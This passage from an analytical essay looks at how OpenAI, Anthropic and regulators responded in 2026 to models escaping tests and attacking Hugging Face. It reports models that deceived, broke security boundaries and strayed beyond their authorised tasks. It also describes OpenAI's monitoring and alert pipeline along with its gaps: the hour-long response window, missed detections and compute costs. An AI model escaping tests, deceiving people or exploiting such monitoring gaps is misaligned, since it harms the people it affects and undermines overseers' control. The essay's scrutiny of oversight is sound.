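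OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Much of the work on Astra still had to be moved to more secure systems.

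OpenAI wrote that the July attack, the Astra results and rapid progress in its own research had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. People who see AI advancing quickly can therefore treat that speed as a reason for stricter rules. But OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, and might have tightened its security even if its leaders had expected slow progress.

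It is hard to judge how much the slowdown set OpenAI back. By early September the company had released the model as GPT-6 Astra, about a month after the warning. The hold on the largest run may have been a bigger setback, but OpenAI announced neither a date nor a specific test for ending it. The Ebola researchers in Congo had written down in advance what result would stop their trial. If OpenAI had set a similar condition for restarting the run, outsiders could have checked whether it resumed because it had the evidence or because it was tired of waiting.

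### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI also changed what happens when a model appears to be breaking out of a test. Under the August rules, automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

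The August rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants a test to continue. After the alert of 27 June, staff let the test go on. Under the new rule, a test stops if the case is doubtful, and anyone who wants it to continue has half an hour to produce the evidence. Running out of time therefore favours stopping, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it favoured going ahead.

Suppose that one in 100 of these alerts is real, and that staff can clear 80 of the 99 false ones in time. They will then pause 20 runs, 19 of them unnecessarily. If each pause delays work by only a few hours, the delays are worth accepting to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. But staff who have paused 19 harmless runs may clear the next alert too quickly, and so begin to treat warnings as normal. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing how many alerts its staff cleared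 and how many of those later turned out to be real.

The rule does not help if the detectors miss the problem. In July, OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Even when the system works, OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and then gives the teams another 30 minutes, and an AI agent can do a lot in an hour. The research team that takes part in the decision may also want its run to continue.

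Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20 percent as much as the activity being monitored, so a job that occupies 1,000 chips needs roughly another 200 for monitoring. A company in a close race would be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

The new measures did not prevent another escape. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed one in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. This escape was probably the failure that David Robinson cited when he resigned.

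### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Google had launched Bard over its reviewers' objections, but at OpenAI the tests stopped the release, or at least gave executives a reason to stop it. OpenAI had promised something like this on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company now required an alignment test before wider internal use of Astra and would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't make safe enough.

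Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected mostly approving comments. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision to halt, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars with brakes that sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process.

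Barez also warned that a company can train a model to do better on the tests it failed without fixing the cause of the failures. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether the underlying problem is gone. To show whether it is, OpenAI could keep some tests entirely out of training and publish both models' results on them.

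OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. Staff must keep models in isolated environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and protect against misuse and misbehaviour after release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

The first two stages matter because dangerous behaviour can begin long before a model is ready for the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that companies often run unreleased models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI has said it "intentionally" left safeguards off in the test that led to the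 attack.

Testers have a legitimate reason to switch off the training or filters that make a model refuse, because they can't otherwise find out the most it can do. But they don't have to switch off monitoring or leave the model with access to the internet.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and saw them as key to any agreement to slow down, since rivals won't rely on a promise that nobody can verify. Anthropic committed to the proposal at once, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

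Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

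OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
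| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
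| What the evaluators can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic cut anything that their findings depended on | How cuts and refusals affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether cuts affected their conclusions |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work. He was glad OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like".

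The rules on talking to staff are particularly strict. Apollo can't publish anything it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This prevents a careless remark from becoming a public accusation, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that isn't written down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

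Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 4 December the limits had raised doubts about whether Apollo could reach a definite finding.

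Under its September principles for assessors, OpenAI can also ask for time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Waiting is sensible if the finding would show criminals how to break into a system. But without a fixed limit on the delay, a company could release its next model before the public learned what was wrong with the last one.

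Giving outside evaluators deeper access to AI companies doesn't always let the public see more. In the spring, METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with exceptions it marks, the companies cut nothing important to its conclusions. In November, Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed-up, a more commercially sensitive subject. Readers may have to take more on trust when evaluators get closer to a company's most valuable work.

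Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, but METR can still have influence by publishing. In May, METR (2026) released both its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. That is useful, but correcting a document is easier than stopping a training run. The monitoring board in the Congo trial could also only make recommendations, but it had a stopping rule to apply, and none of the accounts of the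 AI agreements mentions such a rule.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk.

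The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already fully assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Under the Act, the European Commission can ultimately order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California.

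In May OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to show how it meets both sets of rules. It leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework. TensorFeed, a technology site, takes this to mean that the law can hold OpenAI only to the new document. If so, OpenAI could legally have dropped the rule that slowed Astra. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, might disagree, because OpenAI says the two frameworks together set out its practices.

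Since the July attack, OpenAI's Lehane has called for companies to be required to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models break through during development or testing. This duty would have applied to the July attack. It would help the owners of websites that AI tests have reached, but only if the company notices the break-in, and OpenAI did not notice the July one while it was happening.

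### Calls to slow down and the objections

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the employees weren't simply protesting against their employers.

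The pauses since then don't show that a company could slow down alone for a year while its rivals carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei therefore asked for legislation. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

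METR estimates that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a rival that didn't wait would lengthen the tasks its models could complete by about 46 percent in 60 days and 77 percent in 90. If a law made every company it covered wait, none of them would lose ground to another.

Companies in other countries might not be covered. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This is the race argument applied to countries. It is also emergency framing, because if nothing else matters, dropping any safeguard can be excused. The objection is much stronger against an American pause than against the letter's proposal for an international system. It is harder to say whether China would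 join such a system and whether anyone could verify that it complied.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that an industry can shape regulation to suit itself, for instance by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, and Barez, who favours independent oversight, raised a similar one. But while compulsory assessments would burden companies with less money most, a 60- to 90-day wait would hold back the leading companies most, because they have the strongest models to put to use. Legislators still have to judge whether each rule would reduce the danger, since a self-interested proposal can also be a good one.

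A company's lobbying is a better guide to its intentions than its essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in states including Massachusetts. Lehane says OpenAI has supported independent audits in Massachusetts, and admits that it earlier declined to endorse some of the Californian bills it now backs. The two accounts may describe different drafts or different months. OpenAI's actions when a particular audit bill comes to a vote will be more informative than either account.

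### Employees who distrust the decision-makers

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Researchers and other staff with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

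These are fears about future decisions, and Mills doesn't describe a case in which an executive released a model against such advice. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common the view is in companies with thousands of employees. But some people have said similar things under their own names. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the late summer, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

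The employees' complaint is about profit and competition. They want more caution because they believe AI is becoming extremely powerful, and they don't accuse executives of using short timelines as an excuse.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to its delay in training a recent model. Both replies cite actions the companies have taken, so they are more convincing than a general assurance. But neither addresses the fear that executives would act differently if they had much more to lose.

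Some insiders want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let customers use them only through limited products. Anthropic objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models, supports that objection. The public would also learn less about these models, which worry employees most, than about released ones. For example, Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model at OpenAI but can't publish its findings on that model, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

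### The four features at AI companies

The safeguards at AI companies have mixed results on the four features used to compare the medical safeguards. The last column shows whether each safeguard took effect only after something had gone wrong.

| Safeguard | Written before the crisis | Run by someone without a stake in speed | Able to stop the work | Visible to the public | Only after an incident |
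|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-level rule, applied to Astra | Yes, in 2025 | No, OpenAI's leaders decide | Yes | Yes | No, test results triggered it, though soon after the July attack |
| OpenAI's August training pause and hold | No | No | Yes | Yes, but with no test for resuming | Yes |
| 30-minute rule | No | No, OpenAI's staff decide | Yes | Partly, the rule is public | Yes |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly, OpenAI had tightened its standards in August | No | Yes | Partly | Partly, tests found the fault but the July attack led to stricter standards |
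| METR at Anthropic | No | Mostly | No | Partly, after cuts | Partly, METR reviewed Anthropic's reports before July |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Mostly, though Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No | Partly, after cuts | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, state officials | No | Partly | No |
| EU Code and AI Act | Yes | Yes, EU officials | In principle | Partly | No |

Everyone who stopped a model or a training run in 2026 worked for the company that was building it. The evaluators and Californian officials have less reason to hurry, but they can't stop the work. A medical ethics committee is independent and can refuse to let a study go ahead. Only the European Commission comes close to this. It can take a model off the market, but that wouldn't have prevented an attack by an unreleased model.

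The Critical-level rule shows the value of setting rules early. OpenAI's staff had a written threshold to apply to Astra and announced their conclusion the next day, whereas they wrote the 30-minute rule only after the attack it might have prevented. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, subject to oversight by a board committee, so the rule still depended on their willingness to follow it. Under Amodei's proposal, somebody outside the company would decide whether to block risky training.
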